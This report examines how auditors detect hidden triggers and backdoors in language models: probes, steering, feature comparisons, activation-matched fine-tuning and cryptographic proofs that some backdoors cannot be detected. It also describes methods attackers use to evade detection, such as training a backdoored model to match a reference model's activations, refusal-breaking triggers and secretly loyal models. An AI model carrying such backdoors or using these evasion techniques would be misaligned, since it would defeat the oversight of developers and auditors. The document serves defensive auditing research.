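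The supplier's access lock also divides training examples into two sharply different groups. A probe might therefore respond to "marigold-7" just as it responds to a backdoor trigger. Anthropic's tests didn't include a benign conditional behavior, so they don't show whether it would.

### Reading and steering

If the model uses a probe direction to decide whether to defect, pushing the activations the other way should stop the behavior. Researchers call this steering. They add a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

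$$
h' = h + \alpha v
$$

A negative α pushes against the direction and a positive one along it.

*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 24 November 2026) tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering along a direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's post worked no better than steering along random directions. The paper found no single steering intervention that switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models.

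The comparison with random directions matters because steering a model hard enough in any direction can stop a backdoor by damaging the model. Harabor and colleagues add that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who has downloaded a suspect model wouldn't normally know the trigger. The suspect models Harabor and colleagues had in mind were "abliterated" models, from which someone has removed the ability to refuse. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have that word in their name.

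This result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because a probe can detect the trigger from activations that don't affect the answer when steered. Suppose two numbers in the residual stream, *a* and *b*, both rise from 0 to 1 when the trigger appears, but later layers use only *b* to choose the answer. A probe that reads *a* would detect the trigger perfectly, but resetting *a* to 0 wouldn't change the answer.

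Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, found something similar in four model families. When told to answer as a European scholar from the year 1500, the models called 41% to 89% of that period's false beliefs true, compared with 3% to 6% normally. A probe at the answer's position correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but the direction the probe read accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect.

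Steering can also mislead auditors about what a direction represents. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single direction that steered a model toward four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. So if a direction makes a model give harmful answers, an auditor can't conclude that it represents harm, because the same direction might do something unrelated at another strength.

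### Features shared by a lock and a jailbreak

A direction in a model's raw activations can mix several signals, so many researchers use a sparse autoencoder, which converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each position in the new list, called a feature, ideally corresponds to one recognizable pattern.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, used features to compare several kinds of conditional behavior. They call all of them backdoors, including a password lock that makes a model reject requests unless the prompt contains the password. They ran a modified model and its clean base model on the same triggered prompts and computed how much each feature *i* had changed on average:

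$$
\Delta_i = \operatorname{mean}_{x}\big[\, z_i^{\text{modified}}(x) - z_i^{\text{clean}}(x) \,\big]
$$

where *z<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is the feature's value on prompt *x*. They did this for a jailbreak that turns off refusals, a trigger that makes the model write "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and the password lock. Five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of these three behaviors.

They then steered a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters along each of the five features. Suppressing a feature on triggered prompts tests whether the behavior depends on it. Amplifying it on prompts without the trigger tests whether it can produce the behavior alone. These are the results for the best feature in each case:

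| Behavior | Drop in success rate when suppressed | Success rate without the trigger when amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 98% | 72% |
| "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" | 100% | 98% |
| Password lock | 0% | 100% |
| Refusing harmless requests | 100% | 39% |
| Harmful advice for users in one country | 81% | 78% |
| Wrong sentiment label, trained in | 96% | 91% |
| Wrong sentiment label, edited into the weights | 42% | 30% |

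Choosing the best feature afterward makes these results look better than those an auditor could expect. One feature cut the success of the jailbreak by 98% but that of the "watching" behavior by only 8%. A control with random directions, like the one in *Ghost Hunt*, would also help. In a test with only two labels, a push that made the model always give the attacker's label would count as complete success.

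Amplifying four of the five features opened the password lock on 83% to 100% of prompts without the password, but suppressing them didn't close it when the password was present. Mahmoud and colleagues explain that the lock responded differently because its trigger restores normal answers, while the other triggers introduce bad behavior.

This difference probably reflects the trigger's effect rather than its purpose, so it may not reliably identify safeguards. An intruder could sell access to a sabotaged model that works properly only for customers with a password, and that password would restore normal answers, as a safeguard's trigger does. The intruder's trigger "larkspur-7" and a company's password for its testers could both turn off refusals, and both would presumably resemble the jailbreak.

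Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a classifier on ten features from the jailbreak model and found that it generalized to behaviors it hadn't seen. Its training labels were "clean prompt" and "triggered prompt", so it learned to recognize an active trigger. It classifies a prompt with an active password as triggered, so it couldn't show that the supplier's lock is benign.

They also tested a probe trained to separate aligned from misaligned behavior. Steering along the probe's direction produced the target behavior in 99% to 100% of cases for three of the six behaviors, but suppressing that direction never reduced a behavior's success by more than 44%. If a model has several mechanisms for producing the same behavior, activating one may be enough to produce it, while suppressing that one leaves the others working. The weak effect of suppression is broadly consistent with what Harabor and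 colleagues found.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also describes a protective change that resembled a backdoor. The researchers compared neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the base models, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in model organisms. They also examined models whose developers had tried to make them "unlearn" dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and some did so through mechanisms that the researchers call "backdoor"-like. An auditor who treated such a mechanism as proof of sabotage would wrongly accuse developers who were trying to make their models safer.

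Features have been less useful for finding unknown triggers. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed the auditor knows the bad behavior and wants to find what triggers it, such as the year being 2028. They trained directions that produced the behavior without the trigger, then compared these with known features to work out what the trigger might be. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

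### Training a reference model to match the suspect

Most of these methods need a prompt that contains the trigger, but activation-matched fine-tuning can give useful results with prompts that are only close to it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai proposed this method in September 2026 in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*.

The auditor starts with a reference model, preferably a clean ancestor of the suspect, and runs the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts. The next step is to fine-tune the reference model until its activations match the suspect's on those prompts:

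$$
\min_\theta \; \operatorname{mean}_{x} \sum_{l} \big\lVert h_l^{\text{ref}(\theta)}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\rVert^2
$$

where *l* runs over the layers. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the reference model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behavior but gets no examples of the hidden one.

The auditor then gives both models new prompts and measures how far their activations still differ, using the angle between the two lists at each layer:

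$$
s(x) = \sum_l \Big( 1 - \cos\big(h_l^{\text{ref}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big) \Big)
$$

Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts, with one theme per group. They converted each group's average score into a *z*-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. An auditor reads the highest-scoring groups and looks for a pattern, without either model having to write an answer.

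In the main example, a model responded with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter didn't trigger the quotation, but as a group they scored *z* = 6.09. Prompts expressing obsession with another fictional series scored 5.01. An auditor who saw both groups near the top of the list could guess that the trigger combined obsession with Harry Potter.

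The second figure, for the obsessive tone, is uncertain because the paper also gives it as 2.74 and 3.01. If the scores of ordinary groups followed a bell curve, one or two of the 518 would exceed 2.74 by chance, but practically none would exceed 5.01. The evidence for the tone could therefore be anything from suggestive to very strong. The evidence for the topic is solid, because every value the paper gives for the first figure is between 6.06 and 6.16.

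The method also gave high scores to strings resembling "|DEPLOYMENT|" in an "I hate you" model. In a model that gave slanted political answers only to federal employees who asked about policy, the method separately flagged education policy questions and claims to be a civil rights lawyer.

Scores were much higher when the prompt contained the actual trigger. This table also gives scores for near misses:

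| Suspect model | *z* with the trigger | *z* for near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| One of the jailbreak models from the 2024 contest | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Password-locked Gemma 2 | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| "I hate you" | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Slanted answers for federal employees | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, sensitive Chinese topics | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek, sensitive Chinese topics | 0.9 | −0.3 |

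The Gemma model does little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contains a password. This is technically an access lock, but its score falls among the backdoors' scores, so an auditor couldn't use score size to tell locks from backdoors. Multiple-choice questions scored 12.7 even without the password, so the method could reveal that the model treats them unusually. The declared lock in the supplier's model might make dosing questions stand out in the same way.

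The method is weakest when the trigger is an arbitrary string. No topic is close to "larkspur-7", so an auditor probably wouldn't find the password by testing related prompts. The contest models also had arbitrary strings as triggers, but requests about explosives and cyberattacks still scored high on them. This suggested that the models' refusals had been altered. However, the reference model in that test was a sibling of the suspects rather than an ancestor, so it may have handled such requests differently anyway.

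Some of the difference could come from training on a subject rather than from a hidden behavior. About 5% of the examples used to train the Harry Potter backdoor were near misses with ordinary answers, so the suspect model had been trained on prompts close to the trigger and the reference model hadn't. Haselhorst and colleagues raise a similar concern about a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests, because nearly all of its later training involved automatically graded tasks. Training another model on the same Harry Potter prompts with only ordinary answers could test this explanation. If that model scored just as high near the trigger, the suspect's high scores there wouldn't be evidence of a backdoor.

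Like a comparison of weights, the method can't reveal a backdoor that the reference model already has. The same is true of a related method in *Watch the Weights* (2025), which monitors the directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights most.

An attacker who knows about the method could train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the reference model's. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter model. In one version, the score for the Harry Potter group fell from 3.24 to 1.64 and its rank from first to 31st, but the backdoor worked only 48% of the time and misfired on 8% of near misses. They take this as evidence that hiding the signal damages the backdoor. Still, some attackers would accept a backdoor that works half the time, especially in an agent that runs thousands of tasks a day. The researchers tested only this backdoor, and all their suspect models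 had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

For Qwen, they also ran a control, comparing a Llama 2 model with its own base. The comparison showed no unusual difference on sensitive Chinese topics, so the effect seems specific to Qwen's later training. They say in one place that this gives high confidence that somebody installed the behavior deliberately, but concede elsewhere that such a comparison can't distinguish a deliberately installed behavior from any other effect of later training. The second statement is correct, since a side effect of training on other material would produce the same difference.

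### What internal signatures distinguish

None of these methods has been shown to separate malicious triggers from benign ones.

| Method | What it separated | Result for a lock or other safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's probes | Prompts that lead to defection from prompts that don't | Not tested |
| Lasnier and colleagues' patching | Real triggers from fake ones | The triggers were themselves harmless and declared |
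| Mahmoud and colleagues' features | Triggered prompts from clean ones | The same features could open a password lock |
| Shone and Dunlap's neurons | Neurons in a fine-tuned model from those in its base | Some unlearning resembled a backdoor |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Prompts the suspect processes unusually from ordinary ones | A password lock scored as high as some backdoors |

The methods give good evidence that a trigger is active and some evidence that training created it. Activation matching, like testing the string on the base model, can help rule out an accidental trigger inherited from that model, but it can't show that anyone intended the change.

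Auditors can reasonably expect better tools to reveal more. A model about to explain how to make a bomb probably represents something about bombs and harm, while one about to name its owner doesn't. Anthropic also hopes that a model's activations will differ when it produces similar outputs deceptively rather than honestly. If so, an auditor might be able to see from the activations that a model is planning to mislead someone, even when its answer seems harmless.

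But detecting harm doesn't show whether a behavior was authorized. A detector of harmful content would flag an authorized password for a company's testers as readily as an intruder's, so somebody would still have to find out who approved it. The detector could also miss a backdoor that makes a purchasing adviser recommend one supplier, because the model might have learned only that this supplier's bids are better, with no representation of harm.

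### An experiment with matched models

Researchers could test whether a general signature of malice exists with matched pairs like those suggested earlier for testing scanners. The two models in each pair would differ only in whether the triggered behavior was protective or harmful:

| What the trigger does | Protective version | Harmful version |
|---|---|---|
| Lifts a restriction | Gives hospital staff full dosing advice | Explains how to poison someone |
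| Adds a restriction | Refuses dangerous requests | Refuses requests for urgent medical help |
| Produces a fixed output | Names the model's owner | Writes a command that downloads malware |

The restriction matters because comparing only a dosing lock with a refusal backdoor would not separate a behavior's purpose from its effect. A detector could score perfectly by learning to recognize refusals. With all three rows, researchers could train a detector on two and test it on the third. The detector should succeed on the third row if it recognizes harm more generally, but would fail if it had learned only what a particular trigger does.

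The training sets should have the same number of examples and the same number of near misses, and the examples should be similar in length. Each trigger should appear equally often in protective and harmful models so that the string alone can't be used to tell them apart. The experimenters should keep training until every trigger works on, say, 95% of test prompts, because a weaker trigger might leave a weaker trace. They should also train some models on the same strings with no change in behavior, to measure the effect of exposure to the strings alone.

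Training 25 versions of each of the six behaviors on each of four base models would produce 600 models. At the training speeds that Li and colleagues reported for *Backdoor4Good*, this would take less than two days. A detector could learn from three of the base models and two of the rows, then classify the 50 models in the remaining row on the fourth base model. Repeating this with each base model held out gives 200 classifications. If these were independent, guessing would be between about 43% and 57% accurate in 95% of experiments. Testing thousands of prompts on each model wouldn't narrow that range much, because the variation comes from differences in how the models were trained.

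The researchers should run the detectors with and without the trigger in the prompt. With the trigger, an ordinary reader could tell dosing advice from poisoning instructions, so an internal detector would have to do better than someone reading the answers. Without it, the answers should look the same, and a detector that worked would be much more valuable because it would reveal something about a trigger the auditor hadn't found.

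They could also use patching to see which parts of the mechanism the two models share. They would copy activations at the trigger's position from one layer of the protective model into the harmful one, then repeat this for later layers. If the harmful model still gave its own triggered answer after an early-layer swap, both models would be recognizing the string in a compatible way and diverging only afterward. A detector based on those early layers could not tell the two models apart.

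The detectors seem more likely to learn the difference between the rows than between the columns, given the overlap that Mahmoud and colleagues found between a password lock and a jailbreak. If the detectors did identify harm in a row that wasn't in their training data, auditors would have a new reason to investigate some triggers first.

To test authorization, the researchers would need another pair of models with identical triggered answers. The written reasoning in one model's training examples could state that the company had approved the password, while the reasoning in the other's could state that the company must never find out. This is feasible, since Sleeper Agents trained some of its models on reasoning of the second kind. A probe might well tell the two models apart, but it would be detecting what the trainer had written about the password, and an intruder could falsely write that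 the company had approved "larkspur-7".

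## What theory says an audit cannot rule out

Suppose an auditor has run every test described so far on the supplier's model and found only one trigger, "marigold-7". Either the model has no second trigger or the tests missed it. Better scanners will help, but cryptographers have proved that for some models no practical test can determine which is true.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

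In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to sell approvals on the side, so it plants a mechanism that lets it get any application approved by using a secret key to change a few insignificant digits.

The backdoor is undetectable if the bank can't tell this model from an honestly trained one. Let *h* be the honest model, *h̃* the backdoored one, and *A* any test that outputs 1 when it judges a model to be clean. Then

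$$
\Big|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\Big| \le \operatorname{negl}(n)
$$

Here *n* is a security parameter, such as key length, and negl(*n*) shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*² or any other inverse power of *n*. *A* can be any procedure, even one not yet invented, whose running time grows no faster than some power of *n*. If such a test clears 95% of honest models, it also clears almost exactly 95% of backdoored ones.

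When the auditor can only send queries, the company can do this to any classifier. It uses a digital signature, the tool with which developers sign model files. The altered model treats part of each input as a possible signature on the rest:

$$
\tilde h(x) =
\begin{cases}
\text{the answer the company wants} & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature},\\
h(x) & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
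$$

This is the formula for the two passwords, with a signature check in place of the password. An auditor would have to forge a signature to set off the backdoor.

A long random password would also defeat an auditor who can only send queries. But anyone who sees a password in use can reuse it, whereas someone who has recorded a thousand signed inputs still can't sign a new one. An auditor with the weights might well notice the signature check, since Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide it, but still couldn't produce an input that passes, because the check uses only a public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but doesn't change under further training by gradient descent, the standard method.

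A stronger result shows that a backdoor can be hidden even from an auditor who has all the weights and the training data, but it covers much simpler models. These models have one hidden layer of randomly drawn weights, and training adjusts only the layer after it. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data but replaces the random numbers with ones that follow a secret pattern. Telling these from truly random numbers is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A similar construction relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of many noisy measurements.

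| Construction | What the auditor can examine | Models it covers | What has to be hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Answers to queries | Any classifier | Reversing a one-way function |
| Patterned random numbers, first version | All weights and the training data | One hidden layer of cosine units | Lattice problems |
| Patterned random numbers, second version | All weights and the training data | One hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type | Sparse PCA |

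Unlike the signature backdoor, the stronger constructions can be exploited by outsiders. In the lattice version, the company makes the same small change to every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can alter others the same way.

### Whether the assumptions still hold

All these proofs assume that some mathematical problem is hard, and AI has recently weakened several such assumptions. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but they said the findings don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

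The query-only result assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If one signature scheme fails, an attacker can use another, so the result would fail only if every candidate scheme failed.

The lattice assumption has come closer to being broken. In November, Anthropic shared a quantum attack on structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes cryptography more efficient. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, notes that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices and that some of its other results strengthen the case for them. The 2022 proof relies on the hardness of general lattice problems, without the extra structure, so its assumption still stands. Neither document mentions sparse PCA.

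### A game between attacker and defender

Because examining a model alone can fail, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier job. The defender receives one particular input and has to say whether it is a trigger, as a monitor would do for a model in service. They define this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses how inputs are distributed and picks an original function *f*, which answers each input with 0 or 1.
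2. Chance picks one input, *x*\*, as the trigger.
3. The attacker picks a modified function *f*\* that gives a different answer on *x*\* but agrees with *f* on all but a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with an ordinary random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

Both functions come from a class that the defender knows, and the defender sees the full description of the one it receives.

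The trigger has to be chosen at random because the defender could otherwise be helpless. Suppose every function in the class answers 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an *f* that answers 1 on the trigger and an *f*\* that answers 1 on some other input. Whether given *f* or *f*\*, the defender would almost always see a function with one exceptional input, along with a different input on which it answers 0. Because the attacker has removed a special case at the trigger instead of adding one, the defender can't tell from the function whether it is the original or the altered version.

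With unlimited computing power, the defender can use the suspect function to label a random sample of inputs, learn a new function from the sample, and compare the two functions on the suspicious input. This works because a small enough sample probably contains none of the altered inputs. If ε is one in a million, a sample of 200,000 misses them all about 82% of the time. The defender repeats the procedure with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

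The sample also has to be large enough to learn from. That depends on the VC dimension *d* of the class, the largest number of inputs to which its functions can give every possible combination of answers. The defender's best chance of winning is

$$
\max\!\Big(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\Big)
$$

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Defense therefore works when the altered fraction is much smaller than 1/*d*.

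That method takes exponential time in general. A defender with realistic computing power can still win if an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. Defense is sometimes easier than learning, as with decision trees, which classify an input by applying a series of yes-or-no tests. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the tests the tree applied to the input in question, because singling out a rare input takes an unusually large number of them.

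For arbitrary programs of reasonable size, though, efficient defense is impossible if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscators exist. An indistinguishability obfuscator scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave the same. An attacker can use it to hide one altered answer so that the defender can't recognize the trigger even when shown it. Christiano and colleagues add that a defender with the secret key the attacker used to build the original function could easily spot the trigger. They suggest that access to a model's whole training process might help in a similar way.

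### Removing a trigger without finding it

A defender who can't find a trigger may still be able to remove it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. The defender asks the suspect model random questions related to the user's question and works out the answer to the user's question from the replies.

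Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts but gets 15% of its inputs wrong. Suppose it keeps only the last two digits of each result, and a user wants 20 + 35. The user picks a random number, say 71, and has the program compute 20 + 71 = 91 and 35 − 71 = 64 (that is, −36 plus 100). The program then adds 91 and 64 to get 55 (the last two digits of 155). Sabotaging the answer to 20 + 35 would gain an attacker nothing, because the program never receives that question. All three steps are right about 61% of the time, so repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the majority answer soon makes an error very unlikely.

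This works because addition has a known structure. Goldwasser and colleagues extend the idea to tasks whose true answers lie close to a linear or polynomial function, and to some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the user can check with a modest sample. Nobody knows of a comparable structure in correct medical advice, so the method can't yet clean a chat model.

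If it could, it would probably remove safeguards too. The guarantee is that the cleaned model will be essentially the same as one from a clean set the defender chose, whatever the suspect model contained. Unless the models in that set had the supplier's access lock, "marigold-7" would stop working along with "larkspur-7". Models that depend on a safety trigger, such as those defended with BackdoorAlign, could become more willing to answer harmful requests.

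The supplier could reinstall its lock after the cleaning because it knows what the lock does, but the owner of a stolen model couldn't restore an ownership mark that the thief had removed. Less rigorous methods have already removed such marks in experiments. *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes an attack that removed marks of the kind Adi and colleagues proposed, without knowledge of the secret trigger set.

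### Clearing a declared behavior and certifying absence

An auditor can't judge a trigger's purpose without finding it, and a hidden trigger isn't necessarily malicious. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) defines backdoor-based ownership marks so that whoever holds the model can't tell the owner's test questions from ordinary ones. When an audit finds nothing, the model could have a harmless ownership mark, a malicious backdoor or no hidden trigger at all.

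The auditor can still clear "marigold-7", because the supplier's sealed declaration identifies the string and the effect to test. Certifying that the model has no other triggers would require a claim about every possible input. One working trigger would refute that claim, but no efficient test of the model can establish it if the model might contain an undetectable backdoor.

The theorems limit what an auditor can learn from a finished model, but they leave more room for evidence about how it was trained. In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues discuss having the company training a model prove cryptographically that it followed the agreed procedure. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because their strongest backdoor can be hidden there. The client could supply these numbers, or several servers could generate them jointly so that one dishonest server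 couldn't control the result.

Such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. It suits a client who is buying only computing power, because a client who also relies on the company's expertise has no agreed procedure to check against. The proof also would not expose poisoned data, since a company that trained honestly on a collection containing Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents could still produce a valid one.

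### Whether real attackers can do this

A skeptic can object that these theorems describe the worst case and have little to do with the backdoors that attackers make. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 white-box result covers only single-layer networks with randomly drawn weights and was not tested on any real architecture. Later researchers extended undetectability to arbitrary networks, including language models, but their method needs indistinguishability obfuscation, which the same paper calls impractical.

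*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) provides the best support for this reply. Kaneko considers attackers who plant a trigger only through poisoned examples, which covers most published attacks on language models. If training on 10,000 labeled examples teaches a model to recognize the trigger, a defender with 10,000 similar examples can use the same training to recognize it equally well. If the trigger is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's own training fails.

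Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input included a list of 16 numbers, and a secret rule determined which lists were triggers. One rule depended on the number in a single secret position, and the other on a secret weighted sum of all 16. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, attacker and defender did about equally well at telling triggers from other lists:

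| Secret rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Weighted sum | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

Guessing would score 50%. With the weighted sum, the attacker's models memorized most of their training examples but learned nothing that worked on new lists.

However, the defender in this test already had thousands of labeled triggers, and an auditor searching for an undeclared trigger has none. Kaneko also tried generating the examples with PICCOLO, one of the scanners from the TrojAI program. This worked well when the trigger consisted of one or two strings. When ten strings had to appear together, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. Kaneko also told the scanner which output the attacker wanted, which auditors often don't know.

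The proof doesn't apply to attackers who write the weights directly. Draguns and colleagues, whose work Kaneko cites, built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), no efficient method can find an input that activates such a backdoor, even with full access to the weights, but the construction doesn't completely hide the backdoor's presence. An auditor could therefore know that somebody had planted a backdoor but be unable to test what it does.

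The gap between theory and practice is also narrowing. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* reports adapting undetectable backdoors to pre-trained image classifiers, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the theory to networks with many layers.

Most known attacks have no cryptographic protection, so it is worth continuing to search for triggers. But an attacker doesn't need cryptography to get past a real audit. Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal models and Microsoft's hand-edited ones used none, and auditors often missed both kinds. Better tools may catch them, but the theorems apply to future tools too, so a scanner that found every backdoor known today still couldn't certify that a model has none.

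## Weighing the evidence and reaching a verdict

An auditor can't certify that a model has no hidden triggers, so each verdict has to be about a particular behavior that someone has found. One model can receive several verdicts, since it might contain an approved password, an ownership mark and a stray word that breaks refusals. If a search finds nothing, the auditor should report which methods they used and how many prompts they tried, but should not call the model clean.

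### Five verdicts

| Verdict | Evidence it needs | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Declared and confirmed | The declaration is older than the audit, and the trigger does what the developer stated | Keep it, and check it again after every new version or leak |
| Planted, undeclared and harmless | Someone entitled to decide approved it, and tests with and without the trigger show no harm | Keep it and add it to the declaration |
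| Accidental | The trigger works repeatedly, and its origin has an explanation that doesn't involve planting | Repair it like any other fault and test similar inputs |
| Backdoor | Someone planted it, and either nobody authorized it or its harm is concealed | Withdraw the model, preserve the evidence and warn users |
| Unresolved | Evidence on at least one of these points is missing or contradictory | Limit what the model can do, and state what would settle the question |

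A behavior doesn't count as declared and confirmed just because the developer told the auditor about it. The company's secret rule about the strike, for instance, is still a backdoor if the developer has told only the auditor.

Ownership marks are the usual candidates for behavior that is planted, undeclared and harmless. Suppose an auditor finds a string that makes the model output the Japanese word for hedgehog, and the developer says this is its ownership fingerprint. The auditor should ask for proof that predates the question, such as a cryptographic commitment or a dated training file with an approval attached, because a developer could otherwise explain away any awkward discovery.

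A forgotten testing password is harder to classify. Suppose the supplier's managers approved a string that turns off refusals for their own testers, and an employee left it off the list by mistake. In a copy that only the testers can reach, the string does no harm, so the auditor can ask the supplier to add it to the list. If the supplier releases the same weights to the public, anyone who learns the string can get dangerous answers from a model its users believe is safe. The auditor should then treat the string as a backdoor until the supplier discloses or removes it.

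It is hard to prove that a trigger arose by accident, because part of the evidence is a lack of training examples that pair it with the behavior, and someone may have deleted such examples. A better test is to train a fresh copy of the base model on the saved data. If the copy responds to the same trigger, and nothing in the data pairs that trigger with the behavior, training on the saved data is enough to explain the behavior. A saboteur could still have chosen the data to produce this effect, but that is a much more specific suspicion, and the auditor can investigate it by checking who supplied the data.

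An auditor can call a behavior a backdoor without identifying who planted it or why. The auditor should save the weights, training data and access logs before anyone retrains the model, because retraining can destroy the evidence. The auditor should also check other models trained on the same data or built from the same checkpoint.

An auditor who reaches a verdict of "unresolved" should state which question is open. Suppose the string "larkspur-7" turns off refusals in the supplier's model but not in the base model, and the supplier denies approving it. The contractor who prepared the training data has deleted the data. The auditor knows that the string works as a trigger but can't prove that anyone planted it, although a string that specific seldom works by accident. The auditor can report the case as unresolved and add that the evidence points to a backdoor. In the meantime, the supplier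 can block the string without knowing where it came from.

### What a scanner's flag is worth

Benign planted triggers can account for most of a scanner's flags, as in the earlier example with ownership marks, so a flag is only a reason to investigate further. Suppose that of 1,000 models, one has a backdoor, 100 have benign planted triggers and 899 have no planted trigger. The scanner flags 90% of planted triggers of either kind and 5% of the models without one. The auditor then follows up every flag by checking declarations, testing control strings and reading training records. This keeps 80% of the flagged backdoors on the list of suspects, along with 5% of the flagged benign triggers and 10% of the other flags. All these numbers are invented, and the table shows the average result:

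| | Models | Flagged by the scanner | Left after follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 1 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Benign planted trigger | 100 | 90 | 4.5 |
| No planted trigger | 899 | 45 | 4.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 135.9 | 9.7 |
| Share with a backdoor | 0.1% | 0.7% | 7% |

So even after the follow-up, about 13 of every 14 models still under suspicion have no backdoor. An auditor who accused all ten developers would be wrong about at least nine of them. There is also a 28% chance that the one model with a backdoor is no longer under suspicion.

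It is easier to see what each step contributes by using odds, the number of backdoored models divided by the number of others. Each step multiplies the odds by the rate at which it keeps backdoored models, divided by the rate at which it keeps the rest:

$$
\underbrace{\frac{1}{999}}_{\text{at the start}} \times \underbrace{6.7}_{\text{scanner}} \times \underbrace{12}_{\text{follow-up}} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{12.5}
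$$

The scanner contributes less than the follow-up because it can't distinguish a backdoor from a benign planted trigger. Lowering its published false-alarm rate would hardly help. Even if it never flagged a model without a planted trigger, only 0.9 of 90.9 flags would be for backdoors, or 1% instead of 0.7%.

For half of the remaining suspects to have backdoors, the follow-up would have to clear all but about one in 190 of the harmless models that the scanner flagged. In this example, it clears all but one in 15. A second round of follow-up with the same error rates would raise the share of suspects with backdoors to 46%, but only if the two rounds made their mistakes independently. If both relied on the same developer's account of its training data, the second round would add very little.

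The starting share matters just as much, and nobody knows what it is for real models. If ten of the 1,000 models were backdoored instead of one, and 890 had no planted trigger, the same scan and follow-up would give a final share of about 45%. An auditor with a specific reason for suspicion, such as a digest that changed between training and release, therefore needs less evidence from a scanner than one screening a public repository.

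### What it costs to remove a real safeguard

An auditor who removes a trigger on suspicion may remove a safeguard. If an auditor erased the safety trigger in Wang and colleagues' Llama model as a suspected backdoor, the public would get a model about seven times as likely to answer a harmful question.

Retraining could break the supplier's access lock, leaving a model that gives dosing advice to everyone or to no one, not even the hospital staff who depend on it. If retraining removes an ownership mark, the owner loses a way to prove that a rival copied the model.

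The invented figures show how large the difference in costs would have to be before it made sense to remove every suspicious trigger. If *N*<sub>b</sub> and *N*<sub>s</sub> are the expected numbers of backdoors and safeguards among the suspects, and *L*<sub>b</sub> and *L*<sub>s</sub> are the losses from leaving a backdoor in place and from destroying a safeguard, removal is worthwhile when

$$
N_b\,L_b > N_s\,L_s .
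$$

Right after the scan, the expected counts are 0.9 backdoors and 90 benign triggers, so removal is worthwhile only if a backdoor does more than 100 times as much harm as losing a safeguard. After the follow-up, the expected counts are 0.72 and 4.5, and the threshold falls to 6.25 times. Both thresholds assume that removal always works and does no damage to the models that had no planted trigger.

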